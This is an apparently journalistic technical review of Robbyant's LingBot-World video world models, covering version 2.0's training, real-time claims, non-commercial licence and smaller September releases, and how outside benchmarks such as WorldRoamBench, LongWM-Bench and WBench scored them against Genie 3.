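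The 3D reconstructions provide better evidence of consistency. Reconstruction software combines many views of a scene into a point cloud, a set of points in 3D space. If a wall shifts between frames, its points tend to scatter or form a double surface. Robbyant shows coherent clouds for an indoor, an outdoor and a science-fiction scene. This suggests that the geometry in at least some videos is consistent enough for software to reconstruct, which is a stricter standard than looking right to a viewer. However, Robbyant doesn't measure the remaining error, and modern reconstruction networks can smooth over some inconsistencies because they have learned what rooms and buildings usually look like.

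Robbyant also says on its website that the model has realistic collisions and prevents characters from passing through obstacles. The technical report includes no test of this.

### The limitations Robbyant listed

Robbyant was more cautious in its technical report than in its publicity. It lists six limitations:

- **Memory.** The model remembers only what its context window holds, with no separate store for the scene, so long simulations become inconsistent.
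- **Cost.** It needs data-centre processors and does not run on consumer hardware.
- **Actions.** Users can mainly walk, look around and make other basic movements.
- **Precision.** The model has difficulty acting on one particular object.
- **Length.** Scenes drift as the video gets longer.
- **Number of agents.** It supports only one agent's viewpoint, so two players cannot share a world.

The limits on actions and precision matter most for Robbyant's own robots. Text-triggered events do not make up for these limits, because typing "the drawer opens" does not specify how a robot should move its hand.

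Robbyant planned to add an explicit memory module, reduce drift and expand the range of actions. It also promised to improve the "physics engine". LingBot-World has no physics engine in the usual sense, so Robbyant would have to improve the model's physics through further training or add an engine.

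## LingBot-World 2.0 and the small models, July to September 2026

Robbyant released LingBot-World 2.0, also called LingBot-World-Infinity, on 9 July 2026, a little over five months after the first version. The accompanying paper, *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, addresses in some way each of the six limitations the company listed in January.

| Limitation in January | Change in version 2.0 |
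|---|---|
| Scenes drift in long videos | causal training from the start, and distillation on long runs that the model generates itself |
| Memory covers only the context window | a cache that selects which earlier frames to keep |
| Users can do little except walk and look | a text caption for each chunk, which can call for an attack or a snowstorm |
| Acting on one particular object is difficult | software that tracks objects and suggests actions for them |
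| Only one viewpoint | an interface for several players |
| It needs data-centre processors | a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters |

The multiplayer interface is the least documented of these. Robbyant mentions it in the paper's abstract but does not explain how it would keep two players' views of the same street consistent.

### Causal training and the mixed attention mask

In January Robbyant trained a bidirectional model and switched to causal attention only for LingBot-World-Fast. For version 2.0 it used causal attention throughout its own training, so the slow, high-quality model already generates video in the order a live model needs. The network probably still began with Wan's bidirectional weights, as the first version did. The paper mentions a "base generator" whose quality the training should preserve, and the released code builds on Wan2.2.

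Robbyant first tried teacher forcing, with clean, real footage as the history. It found that the longer this history grew, the more the model relied on it instead of predicting what came next. The model overfitted and its pictures got worse. This is probably because little changes in a video within half a second, so a model can reach a low error by copying the last clean frame and gets little training in making a picture.

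The remedy is a Mixture of Bidirectional and Autoregressive attention, or MoBA. An attention mask is a table that determines which parts of the input the network may combine, and MoBA adds a second block to the teacher-forcing mask. For a clip of three chunks, the training works like this:

| Part being restored | Clean chunks it can use | Noisy chunks it can use | Text it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
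| Causal part, chunk 1 | none | 1 | background, caption 1 |
| Causal part, chunk 2 | 1 | 2 | background, captions 1–2 |
| Causal part, chunk 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | background, captions 1–3 |
| Bidirectional part | none | all three | one caption for the whole clip |

In the bidirectional part, every chunk is noisy, so the network has no clean frame to copy. It has to infer the scene from the noise, the text and the relations between chunks, much as an ordinary video generator does. Robbyant says this prevents the overfitting, prepares the model for clips of different lengths and eases its transition from bidirectional to causal generation. During play, the model uses only the causal pattern.

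The explanation is plausible, but Robbyant does not report results for a model trained without the bidirectional part. It shows sample frames in which its pretrained model stays sharper than two other causal models. Those models also differ from Robbyant's in data and training, so the frames cannot isolate the effect of the mask.

Robbyant leaves the mismatch between real and generated histories to the distillation stage.

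### A caption for every chunk

Version 2.0 accepts two kinds of control, camera poses and text. Camera poses enter the network as before, through Plücker embeddings and adaptive layer normalisation. The list of pressed keys that the January report described no longer appears as an input, so when a player presses the attack key, the software gives the generator a sentence about the attack.

For this to work, the text has to take effect at the right moment. Suppose an archer draws a bow in chunk 5 and releases the arrow in chunk 6. When the network restores chunk 5, it can use the background description and captions 1 to 5, but the later captions are masked. If it could also use caption 6, it would learn to prepare for an arrow that, in live play, nobody has asked for yet.

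In January, Robbyant wrote timed captions for five-second intervals, but it now captions each chunk. Its software tracks five things separately: whether the subject is visible, how it moves, what it is interacting with, what is changing in the surroundings, and what stays still. The captions can therefore describe a man walking across several chunks while rain starts in one of them. Where a recording includes control signals, the software uses them to find short actions that it might miss by looking at only some of the frames. A final pass removes anything that reveals later events, so "he walks towards the door he will open" would become "he walks towards the door".

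The footage comes from first-person videos that Robbyant collected, from games and Unreal Engine, and from the web. The first-person videos show hands handling objects, and the synthetic footage provides exact timings for jumping, attacking, driving and flying. As in January, Robbyant does not give the amount of video or the share from each source.

Text allows a wide range of actions because no action needs its own key, but a prompt like "the knight swings his sword" leaves the angle and speed of the swing to the model.

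### Distillation in two stages

The pretrained model takes too many denoising steps per chunk for live play. Robbyant reduced the number with consistency distillation and then applied distribution matching distillation (DMD). Of the two methods, it had used only DMD in January.

A diffusion model carries each piece of noise along a path to one particular clean result. Consistency distillation trains a student model to predict that result from every point on the path, so it can jump ahead instead of following the path in small steps. For example, if a model generates single numbers with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, noise with the value 1 passes through about 1.71 halfway and ends at 3. The student should predict 3 from both the starting value and the halfway value.

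Robbyant trains for this by comparing neighbouring points:

L = E[d(G(xₜ, t), G⁻(x̃ₜ₋Δₜ, t − Δt))]

Here xₜ is a point on the path, and x̃ₜ₋Δₜ is the point that the teacher reaches from it in one short step towards the clean video. G is the student, G⁻ is a slowly changing average of its recent versions, and d measures how far apart the two predictions are. Consistency models normally return their input unchanged at t = 0, where the video is already clean. This fixes the correct output at that end of the path, and training extends it point by point to noisier inputs until the student can predict the clean video from pure noise.

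The student's pictures may still be less detailed than the teacher's, and its errors can build up over a long run. DMD then corrects its output on long videos that the student has generated. The January model was also trained on its own videos, but with a bidirectional teacher that scored each clip as a whole. In version 2.0, the scores for each chunk depend only on the past and the current controls. The teacher and student therefore have the same task, but the teacher can no longer use later frames to score earlier ones.

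In its account of version 2.0, Robbyant does not mention the discriminator it added in January. The company gives no scores for the student before and after either stage. PyTorchKR's *LingBot-World 2.0* (2026), an introduction on a Korean developers' forum, notes that the example command for the released model uses four steps per chunk, the same number LingBot-World-Fast normally takes.

### How the system reaches 720p at 60 frames per second

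Robbyant states that version 2.0 responds fast enough "to drive 720p video streams at 60 fps". The figure describes a whole system, in which the video model is one component:

1. Several processors share the work of the distilled model, with compiled code and faster attention routines.
2. Separate processors decode finished latent frames while the model starts on the next ones.
3. The server sends pictures to the player as soon as it has decoded them, without waiting for the rest of the chunk.
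4. A small network called a refiner enlarges and sharpens the frames, then synthesises new ones between them.

The refiner probably contributes most of the pixels that a player sees. Robbyant does not give the size or rate of the video before refinement, but its example commands produce 480p, and RealRebelAI's *LingBot-World-v2 14B causal-fast*, an outside developer's conversion of the model, recommends 16 frames per second. If the live system starts from the same video, the calculation is:

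- from the video model: 480 × 832 × 16 = 6.4 million pixels per second
- on the screen: 720 × 1,280 × 60 = 55.3 million pixels per second

The video model would then supply about 12% of the pixels, and the refiner would generate 44 of every 60 frames. Games often use similar methods to raise their frame rates, and the approach takes far less computation than running a network of 14 billion parameters for every frame. However, the increase from January's 16 frames per second to 60 therefore doesn't measure how much faster the model became.

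The extra frames also do not make the controls more responsive. They smooth the movement between two pictures the model has already made, so the refiner cannot add them until it has the second picture. Sending frames early does shorten the delay after a key press. Robbyant publishes no figure for that delay, but *蚂蚁灵波世界模型2.0正式发布！两大首创* (2026), a report of the launch by the Chinese gaming site 3DM, describes it as almost none.

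The paper also omits the number and type of processors. According to DoNews's *蚂蚁灵波开源三款 LingBot-World 2.0 世界模型* (2026), 720p at 60 frames per second requires more computing power and a matching setup.

Outsiders cannot check the figure by installing the same system. In the July model card, also titled *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, Robbyant writes: "We do NOT plan to release our deployment code." The card refers developers to SGLang and NVIDIA's FlashDreams instead, and its list of downloads does not include a refiner. The example command for the 14-billion-parameter model uses eight processors to generate 361 frames, or about 22 seconds of video at 16 frames per second, at 480p from a prepared camera path.

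People without such hardware could try the model through Reactor, a web platform, or LingGuang, a Chinese mobile app. Robbyant warned in the July card that these versions lacked some functions. It invited people to its stand at WAIC, the artificial intelligence conference in Shanghai, for the full system.

### The director and the pilot

Robbyant builds what it calls an agentic harness around the video model. It borrows the term from programming assistants, where a harness lets a language model inspect files, act and pursue a goal over many turns. A vision-language model, the "director", takes the current image as input and generates suggestions for what could happen next. Each suggestion appears on screen beside a key. When the player presses the key, the system sends the suggestion to the video model as text.

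Space always makes the character jump, and P makes it glide. U and O trigger actions the director has chosen to suit the character, such as a sword stroke or a shot, while F and G change the surroundings. Players can assign their own events to the number keys. In Robbyant's example, the character is an eagle above the clouds, and the player has assigned a steep dive, a storm and a sharp turn.

The paper uses the word "pilot" in two senses. In the abstract and introduction, the pilot is an agent that reads the scene and decides what the character should do, such as step forward or strike an enemy. In the harness section, the pilot is the video generator itself, which draws whatever the director proposes. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, which tried the system before its release, repeats both descriptions in one article.

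Robbyant can claim to have built a world that plays itself only if something chooses the character's moves, which a video generator does not do. In the interface Robbyant describes in detail, a person chooses from the director's suggestions. The paper does not name the model behind an autonomous pilot, explain its training or report how often it completes a task. It states that Robbyant is releasing the harness, but the instructions on the project's code page, Robbyant's *lingbot-world-v2* (2026), cover only generating video.

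To let players act on particular objects, the director picks out things in the scene and the program SAM (Segment Anything Model) tracks their positions on screen from chunk to chunk. A player can select a door and push it open, or turn a football over to inspect its panels. The video model receives only a new description of what happens to the object. Robbyant shows successful examples but does not say how many attempts failed.

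In 爱范儿's trial, a world based on a picture from an *Assassin's Creed* game was ready about two seconds after the reporter clicked the button. The character walked forward and swung a flaming blade when the reporter held the keys for both actions. In a shooting game, the character's pistol turned into an automatic rifle after a while, and the character reloaded it. 爱范儿 enjoyed the change, which suits a toy world, but a player who had saved the pistol for a reason would see it as a fault.

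### An hour without lasting memory

Robbyant's main evidence that the model does not drift is a single 60-minute session, six times as long as its longest run in January. The session covers 20 scenarios, and the paper shows frames sampled from it. The company reports no visible loss of quality and concludes that the stability is "structural" rather than the result of a favourable clip.

The pictures show only that the model produced sharp, coherent scenes after an hour at least once. That is a large advance on systems that blur within minutes. But the hour was divided among 20 scenarios, an average of three minutes each. When the text changes the location, errors in the old one, such as a building that has begun to lean, can disappear with it. The run therefore tests whether the model can keep making good pictures much more than whether it can maintain one town for an hour.

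Sampled frames can also miss short failures, as with the ten-minute video in January. Robbyant doesn't report how many sessions it tried or give image-quality scores for the first and last minutes. It says version 2.0 matches or exceeds the picture quality of the strongest closed systems, but it supports this with selected frames, and the paper contains no numerical comparison with any other model.

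A table grades the models in words instead of scores. For length, it gives version 2.0 "Hours (Infinite)" and all five rivals "Minutes". For "Semantic Interaction", it gives version 2.0 "Infinite", Genie 3 "Few", and the first LingBot-World "None", although Robbyant had demonstrated typed events with that model in January. PyTorchKR cautions that Robbyant made the table itself and chose categories that match its own model's strengths.

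The commands for the released model help to explain how a run can last so long. They set an attention window of 18 and a "sink" of 6, much like NVIDIA's short-cache version of LingBot-World-Fast. If these numbers count latent frames, each new chunk draws on at most the last 4.5 seconds of video and roughly the first 1.3 seconds of the session. Each chunk then takes the same amount of computation after an hour as after a minute. The opening frames also contain few accumulated errors, so they may help to keep colours and sharpness steady.

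That design leaves out nearly everything in between. Robbyant acknowledges that the most fundamental limitation of version 2.0 is that when a player returns to a place that has left the context window, the model tends to generate it again rather than recall it. The world is "persistent in appearance but not in identity", in the paper's words. A reporter for 爱范儿 steered a small dog back to where it had been and found a wall that had not been there before. Robbyant had limited the cache in that test version so that places stayed consistent for only a few seconds, and it planned to let users adjust the limit. On *WorldRoamBench*, an outside benchmark, version 2.0 later ranked first for picture quality in third-person scenes but fourth of five for memory.

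The live system has a more flexible cache, which keeps or discards earlier frames depending on the current controls. In principle, it could keep a view of the gate while the player walks round the courtyard. Robbyant does not explain the selection rule or measure its effect, and it notes that the memory required grows with the length of a session while the hardware stays the same. Version 2.0 therefore runs much longer than its predecessor without a matching gain in its memory of earlier scenes. After an hour, its statues may still be recognisable as statues but differ from those the player saw earlier.

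Robbyant lists three other limitations:

- **Identity and style.** Over very long runs, characters can change subtly and the art style may drift. This sits awkwardly with the paper's description of the world as "drift-free".
- **Physics.** The model learns from pixels alone, with no explicit geometry or collisions, so people and objects sometimes pass through one another.
- **Cost.** The distilled model still needs substantial computing power to run live.

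Causal attention makes the network use only the past, but a network can predict from the past without having learned that walls are solid. 爱范儿's article is therefore wrong to compare causal generation to running a physics engine inside the model.

### A non-commercial licence

The model is licensed under Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0, which lets people copy and alter it for non-commercial purposes if they credit Robbyant. Anyone who shares an altered version must do so under the same terms. Robbyant's press release on Business Wire nevertheless announced an "open-source release", and IT Brief New Zealand reported an "open-source licence".

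Version 2.0's licence is more restrictive than the Apache 2.0 licence of January. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, requires a licence to permit any kind of use, including business. By that standard, version 2.0 has open weights but is not open-source. A university can study it and publish an adapted version, but a game studio that wants to sell a product would need separate permission from Robbyant or have to build on the first version.

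Wan2.2, the underlying model, has an Apache licence, which did not require the change. *ABot World 0 5B LF*, another interactive model built on Wan2.2, kept the permissive terms. Robbyant does not explain its choice. 爱范儿 describes non-commercial licences as increasingly common for models in 2026, and says Robbyant would offer a developer kit through partners such as Reactor. A company that hopes to earn money from hosted access has a reason to stop others from selling the same service.

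### The three models of September

The July release contained weights only for the distilled model with 14 billion parameters. The paper had already presented a companion version with 1.3 billion parameters, but the model card listed it as forthcoming. Robbyant released the smaller version on 10 September, together with two larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
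| Causal-fast | 14 billion | 9 July | live generation |
| Small | 1.3 billion | 10 September | live generation on one consumer graphics card |
| Causal Pretrain | 14 billion | 10 September | further training and evaluation |
| Bidirectional | 14 billion | 10 September | a teacher for distilling other models |

Small is the most important model for people without a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 2.6 gigabytes, compared with 28 for the larger model. It also needs Wan's text encoder and video decoder, which Robbyant supplies with the larger model but leaves out of Small's download.

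Robbyant says that Small runs in real time on a single consumer card. It does not say which card is fast enough or give a frame rate, and its example command uses four processors at 480p. The command does not disprove the claim, because the software can divide Small's 12 attention heads, units that compute attention in parallel, among any number of processors that divides 12 evenly, including one. In July, 爱范儿 reported that the small model would produce steady 720p video at 60 frames per second on a consumer card, but DoNews's September report gives that speed for more powerful hardware.

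Robbyant did not publish a comparison of Small and the larger model with the release. The Chinese technology site 智东西, reporting on the launch in *蚂蚁灵波世界模型开源，最小参数1.3B，消费级显卡可跑* (2026), said the quality, speed and stability of the new models were still unclear. It considered the weather in Robbyant's videos exaggerated and not very realistic, and quoted a user who wanted to see the small and large models side by side. Small has less than a tenth of the larger model's parameters, so some loss of detail or control would be unsurprising.

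Independent experience with running LingBot-World on modest hardware comes from the larger model. RealRebelAI compressed its weights to about 11.7 gigabytes and ran it on an RTX 3070, a gaming card with eight gigabytes of memory. The model runs on this card only because the software streams the weights from the computer's main memory. RealRebelAI also had to reduce the default picture size to 256 by 448 pixels and the attention window from 18 to 6, because the cache alone takes up about 21 gigabytes at the original settings. Hobbyists can therefore use the model, but they can't play it interactively, since they have to write a camera path in advance and wait for the finished video.

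The other two September models are mainly for researchers. They can adapt Causal Pretrain, the slow causal model, to a new setting, such as warehouses, before they distil it. They can also run it and the distilled model on the same inputs to measure how much quality the faster version loses. Robbyant has never published figures for this comparison. In September, Robbyant presented Bidirectional as the teacher for training live models, although the July paper gives that role to the causal pretrained model and describes no separate bidirectional one. The code page has commands for running the causal models but none for Bidirectional.

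智东西 argues that the three releases open the whole chain of development, because other developers can distil a small model for one purpose without repeating Robbyant's pretraining. Those developers still have to write the training code and find the data. The July list also included a planned release of a pretrained version of the small model, which no longer appears on the list.

爱范儿 reported in July that Small would come with a commercial licence, but Robbyant's code page puts the entire project under the non-commercial licence and lists no exception. So a start-up could not sell a warehouse model it distilled from Bidirectional.

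Robbyant has since turned back to robots. On 10 November it released weights and inference code for LingBot-Touch, which helps robot hands use touch (TechNode, *Ant Group’s Robbyant open-sources tactile AI model for robot hands*, 2026). The collections listed on Robbyant's *LingBot-Navi* page include a second version of LingBot-Map, but no LingBot-World after version 2.0.

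## What outside benchmarks found, May to November 2026

Robbyant never published a test that scored LingBot-World and Genie 3 side by side. Outside researchers began doing so in May 2026. They operated Genie 3 through its web page with automated key presses and gave the open models the same pictures and commands. The most detailed of these tests is WorldRoamBench, whose paper has also been titled *WorldOdysseyBench* (2026). It has 1,006 cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds, set in nature, cities and interiors. Its current version covers twelve models, including LingBot-World-Fast and the 14-billion-parameter live model from LingBot-World 2.0.

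### From a finished video to a score

*WorldRoamBench* gives equal weight to action, visual quality, physics and memory.

An action case starts from a picture with plenty of open space and holds one key at a time, with up to two changes of key. Software recovers the camera's path from the finished video and works out, in steps of four frames, which keys would have produced it. If T₀ and T₄ are the camera poses at the start and end of a step, the movement between them is T₀⁻¹T₄. When the distance moved exceeds a threshold, the software records W, A, S or D according to the direction. It decodes turns from the change in angle.

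If the command is W (forward) and the camera moves forward while turning slowly to the right, the software records "forward and look right". Those frames fail on strict accuracy, which requires an exact match, but pass on partial accuracy, which requires only one movement in common. A third measure compares the whole path with the ideal one and divides the error by the distance covered, so that slow movement isn't penalized. The first-person action score is the average of the three.

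For visual quality, other software rates every frame for sharpness and for appeal, then averages the ratings over windows of three seconds. Drift is the fall from the best window to the worst:

D = (s_best − s_worst) / s_best

If the best three seconds average 0.70 and the worst 0.56, D is 0.2. Comparing only the start and end of a video would miss a picture that collapses halfway and then recovers. Happy Oyster, a closed interactive world model from Alibaba, shows a similar dip after about five seconds. Drift scores are comparable only between runs of similar length, because longer videos contain more three-second windows and so more chances of a bad one.

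In the physics cases, the camera or character moves into walls, along ledges, past reflections and down long corridors. For first-person collisions, software checks whether the recovered camera path shows any effect of the obstacle. Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Plus judges reflections and shadows. Another test compares generated frames with reference views from the 3D engine that supplied the scene. Runs in which the camera never moved do not count.

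In the memory cases the camera goes out and comes back. Models often turn too far or too late, so the software first finds the moment when the model actually turned round. It then builds one 3D point cloud from the footage before that moment and another from the footage after it, and aligns the two. Let δ(A→B) be the average distance from a point in cloud A to the nearest point in cloud B. Even two scans of an unchanged room would not match point for point, so the benchmark also splits each cloud at random into halves and measures the distance σ between them. The first half of the memory score is then

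retention = min(1, σ(before) / δ(before→after)).

The second half of the score swaps the two point clouds, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two halves. If a statue has vanished by the time the camera returns, its points have no close neighbours in the other cloud, so the first ratio, retention, falls. An extra statue lowers the second ratio instead. If σ is 1 centimetre and δ is 2 centimetres in one direction and 1 centimetre in the other, the ratios are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.67.

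These distances do not measure colour. A red door that came back blue, with the same shape and position, would lower a model's score little or not at all, so the memory scores may be too high.

### What "comparable to Genie 3" amounts to

These are the results for the two LingBot models and Genie 3, out of 100. The overall score is the plain average of the four scores below it, so the LingBot models' visual scores can be calculated from the other scores.

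| Measure | LingBot-World | Version 2.0 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, first-person | 58.77 | 63.90 | 70.32 |
| Action | 90.78 | 90.74 | 76.31 |
| Visual quality | 69.3 | 68.5 | 66.2 |
| Physics | 31.08 | 43.52 | 66.67 |
| Memory | 43.93 | 52.80 | 72.09 |
| Memory, runs of more than 30 seconds | 26.34 | 35.15 | 61.84 |
| Third-person control rate (%) | 35.50 | 53.78 | 83.82 |

In January Robbyant had told the press that its model's benchmark performance was comparable to Genie 3's. On these figures, that is fair for picture quality, and the model was better than Genie 3 at following a camera path. But it was clearly worse at memory and at physics, where the January model scored less than half as much as Genie 3. Someone making a 15-second pan across a landscape might not have cared which model they used, but someone trying to find their way back through a building would quickly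 have noticed the difference.

Version 2.0 closed a little under half of the overall gap, entirely through better physics and memory.

Genie 3 and the open models differed most on collisions. Genie 3 scored 61.50 on mechanics, which covers walls, falls and how objects deform under pressure, while every open model scored below 8. Robbyant had promised on its website that characters would not pass through obstacles. Genie 3 also walked through walls, more often when the view contained no hand, cup or weapon, and describing the viewer as human in the text did not fully fix this. *WorldRoamBench* suggests that such models rely partly on visual patterns learned from training footage, which would make a visible gun a cue that walls are solid.

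The LingBot models' lead on action should be given less weight because they received more precise input than Genie 3. The researchers converted each key press into a camera path for the LingBot models, at 0.02 units of distance or 0.75 degrees of turn per frame, so these models received the exact camera positions to follow. Genie 3 received only key presses, through a browser, and had to determine how far each one should move the view. The researchers also cut the delay from the start of Genie 3's videos before scoring them. The action scores show that LingBot-World follows a prescribed path accurately, but they are weak evidence of how responsive it feels to play.

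In cases where the pressed key changed once, version 2.0 scored 97.2% on partial accuracy but 80.6% on strict accuracy. Only one key was down at any time, so in the frames that counted only toward partial accuracy, the camera made the right movement plus some other movement, unless the software misread the camera's path.

#### Longer runs

Version 2.0 scored about 72 for memory on runs of up to 15 seconds, not far behind Genie 3's 80.10. On runs of more than 30 seconds, its score fell by half, while Genie 3's fell by less than a quarter. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that keeps its opening frames and the last few seconds. A short loop returns to the opening view, which is still in the cache, but the cache no longer holds views from the middle of a long walk.

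Robbyant had rebuilt its training for version 2.0 largely to prevent drift, yet the model's picture quality score fell by 11.5% from the shortest runs to the longest, compared with 10.9% for the January model and 5.3% for Genie 3. Longer videos contain more windows, which accounts for some of the drop in all three models. Version 2.0 was therefore no steadier than its predecessor within the first minute. It may be steadier in longer videos, but *WorldRoamBench* stops at 60 seconds.

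#### Third-person play

The control rate is the share of 476 third-person cases in which software could follow the character from start to finish. A case fails if the character vanishes, jumps to another spot or abruptly changes size. The January model passed just over a third of the cases, version 2.0 just over half, and Happy Oyster 96.43%. Neither LingBot model has a setting for first-person or third-person view, so both rely on the starting picture and the training data to establish that there is a character to keep.

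### Runs of up to three minutes

*LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) has 300 tasks of 60 to 180 seconds, half testing control and half testing memory. The control is harder than in *WorldRoamBench* because an average task has about 41 separate commands and 38% of the segments combine several keys.

Their memory test compares pictures instead of geometry, so it should detect a door that has changed colour. DINOv2, a vision network, turns each frame into a list of features. The global memory score measures how closely the view on each return to a place resembles the first view of it, with more weight on returns after a longer time. The local score compares each return with the one before it.

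The table gives the scores of version 2.0 and some of the eleven other models. "Physical causality" covers things like gravity, support and collisions. "Scene evolution" measures whether a process already under way, such as melting or drifting, continues as it should.

| Model | Translation | Rotation | Global memory | Local memory | Physical causality | Scene evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
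| LingBot-World 2.0 | 85.38 | 88.21 | 46.41 | 52.72 | 44.13 | 14.15 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 69.03 | 95.88 | 79.81 | 86.78 | 36.62 | 12.86 |
| DreamX-World | 94.26 | 90.32 | 68.92 | 72.25 | 46.11 | 35.70 |
| Happy Oyster | 79.64 | 93.33 | 62.78 | 62.50 | 50.72 | 21.77 |
| Cosmos 3 | 42.49 | 23.64 | 79.27 | 82.57 | 36.30 | 10.56 |
| Genie 3 | – | – | – | – | 67.44 | 21.55 |

Of the eleven models tested, version 2.0 ranked second on translation and eighth on global memory. Its local memory score is higher than its global one, so a place the player revisits looks more like it did on the last visit than on the first. Ten of the eleven models show this pattern, which is consistent with a model redrawing a place on each visit and moving a little further from the original each time.

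Lyra 2.0, an open model from NVIDIA, has far better memory than LingBot-World 2.0. Both have 14 billion parameters, so the difference does not come from network size. Lyra 2.0 estimates the geometry of each frame it generates and uses this to find earlier frames that show the place it is about to draw. However, in *WorldRoamBench* it generated 80 frames at a time, or five seconds of video at its 16 frames per second, compared with one second for LingBot-World 2.0. A player who pressed a key at the wrong moment would wait five seconds for the camera to react, however fast the hardware. Lyra 2.0 therefore suits someone who plans a route in advance.

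DreamX-World, an open model with five billion parameters, beat version 2.0 on all twelve measures in the benchmark, including the six not shown here. A model of modest size can evidently have both good control and a usable memory.

The memory scores of Cosmos 3, also from NVIDIA, need more caution. They nearly match Lyra 2.0's, but Cosmos 3 carried out fewer than a quarter of the commands to turn, and the memory test is easier when the camera hardly turns. Wang and colleagues therefore provide a second ranking that includes only runs in which the camera did return.

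Version 2.0 scored 60.43 for the quality of individual frames, tenth of the twelve models and below Genie 3 (64.60) and Happy Oyster (63.91). The differences are small, since most of the models scored between 60 and 70. Still, this test does not support Robbyant's claim that version 2.0 matched or exceeded the picture quality of the strongest closed systems.

This November benchmark is the longest outside test of LingBot-World, but it has no control or memory scores for Genie 3, the model Robbyant most wanted to match, because the hosted version stops after 60 seconds. Genie 3 was still Google's entry, fifteen months after its announcement. According to *WorldRoamBench*, the hosted version also runs at 20 frames per second, slightly below the announced 24.

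### WBench and the camera that barely moved

One benchmark, *WBench*, puts LingBot-World ahead. Researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan released it in May, comparing 20 models on 158 navigation cases. These are its five main results for the two models. The navigation result stands in for interaction because neither model was tested on typed instructions.

| Measure | LingBot-World | Genie 3 |
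|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| Match with the described setting | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| Navigation | 79.8 | 73.3 |
| Consistency | 89.9 | 82.6 |
| Physics | 71.2 | 65.7 |

LingBot-World's consistency score is the highest of all 20 models. Part of that score comes from a memory test in which the camera turns away and back, and software compares the view on return with the first frame. LingBot-World scored 92.7 and Genie 3 scored 79.9. A camera that never turned would get a perfect score, so *WBench* adds a second version that also checks the frames in between and lowers the score if none of them differs much from the first. On this version, LingBot-World's score falls to 67.1, while Genie 3's barely changes, at 78.4.

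Much of LingBot-World's apparent memory came from a lack of movement. The headline consistency score averages the corrected and uncorrected memory scores with six other measures, so most of the inflation remains.

In the same benchmark, 66.2% of LingBot-World's videos and 92.4% of Genie 3's counted as dynamic on VBench's measure of movement. This reverses the order in Robbyant's January comparison table, which had graded LingBot-World's motion "high" and Genie 3's "medium". The measure is crude, but it is the one Robbyant had relied on.

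The physics scores also contradict those of *WorldRoamBench*, and here the two benchmarks measure different things. *WBench* uses a vision-language model to judge from video frames whether events are plausible. Collisions are one of seven effects it may check, and only in scenes where they apply. A second model checks for distorted shapes and objects that pass through each other. Across the 20 models tested, the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.84 with video quality. A model can score well by generating clean video of scenes where little happens. The *WorldRoamBench* cases deliberately provoke a collision or a fall, which makes them more relevant to robotics and games.

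*WBench* probably tested LingBot-World-Base, whereas *WorldRoamBench* tested Fast. If so, the favourable scores in *WBench* are for a model that users can't play live.

Two other benchmarks from the spring add less. *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,900 tasks but did not include LingBot-World or Genie 3. Its results are useful mainly for showing the limits of short tests. HY-World 1.5 came first, with 0.85 out of 1 on a memory test that uses clips of about five seconds and compares frames at equal distances from the midpoint of a there-and-back run. In *WorldRoamBench*, the same model's memory score was 77.23 on runs of up to 15 seconds and 38.10 on runs of more than 30. Pairing frames by their position in the clip also assumes that the model turned round exactly when told to, and many do not.

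Xu, Lin and colleagues published WorldMark in April. Its 500 cases, in first and third person, run for 20 to 60 seconds. It measures how well models follow controls and keep their geometry consistent, but it does not test physics or visual drift, so it cannot settle the disagreement over LingBot-World's physics.

All three benchmarks that tested a LingBot model found that it follows camera commands well. They also found, once *WBench* corrects for stillness, that its memory for places lags behind the best systems. Results for physics and picture quality depend on the test.

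### A much lower score, explained

*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (July 2026) presents ABot-World-0, a rival interactive model from Alibaba's mapping service Amap. The paper reports a strict accuracy of 0.3235 for LingBot-World on WorldRoamBench, but the benchmark's current text gives 91.17 out of 100.

The two numbers describe different things. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, with ten models, listed separate scores for third-person play. Multiplying each of them by the model's control rate produces the July figures:

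| Model | Third-person strict accuracy | Control rate | Product | Printed in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | 70.71 | 45.75% | 32.35 | 0.3235 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 77.25 | 21.23% | 16.40 | 0.1640 |
| Happy Oyster | 62.98 | 84.43% | 53.17 | 0.5317 |
| Genie 3 | 60.75 | 77.36% | 47.00 | 0.4700 |

The same multiplication reproduces, to the last digit, all 28 scores that the July table gives for these four models. The benchmark itself multiplies by the control rate only when calculating the overall third-person score. The table does so for every measure, which makes its numbers easy to misread. For example, it lists 0.2898 for the beauty of LingBot-World's pictures, when the actual rating was 63.35 out of 100. Readers can't tell from the caption that the scores are for third-person play or that they include the control rate.

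The low figures therefore reflect a real weakness, since LingBot-World lost track of the character in more than half the cases, but they aren't evidence that it does not respond to its controls. ABot-World-0 has a strict accuracy of 0.5266 in the same table, but without its control rate, its accuracy in the cases that passed cannot be calculated.

ABot-World-0 also matters to Robbyant because it runs on a single desktop graphics card. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* reports that it generates 720p video at up to 16 frames per second on one RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, using about 19 gigabytes of the card's memory. The first frame appears 1.2 seconds after a key press. Reaching the top speed requires storing most of the network's numbers in four bits. The developers prefer eight bits, which lowers the speed to about 13 frames per second. These are the developers'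 own measurements, but they include the card, the delay and the memory use, none of which Robbyant gave for its small model in September.

ABot-World did less well in an outside test by Wang and colleagues, scoring 34.57 for global memory and 17.44 for physical causality, both well below version 2.0's scores. They list the model at 0.5 billion parameters, but the July paper describes one with five billion, so they may have tested a smaller model from the ABot family.

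### How far to trust the tests

The researchers changed the cases and much of the scoring software between the two versions of *WorldRoamBench*, so comparing the versions gives an unplanned check on how stable its scores are.

| First-person score | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World, overall | 64.25 | 58.77 |
| Genie 3, overall | 73.81 | 70.32 |
| LingBot-World, physics | 47.32 | 31.08 |
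| Genie 3, physics | 68.95 | 66.67 |
| LingBot-World, memory | 50.39 | 43.93 |
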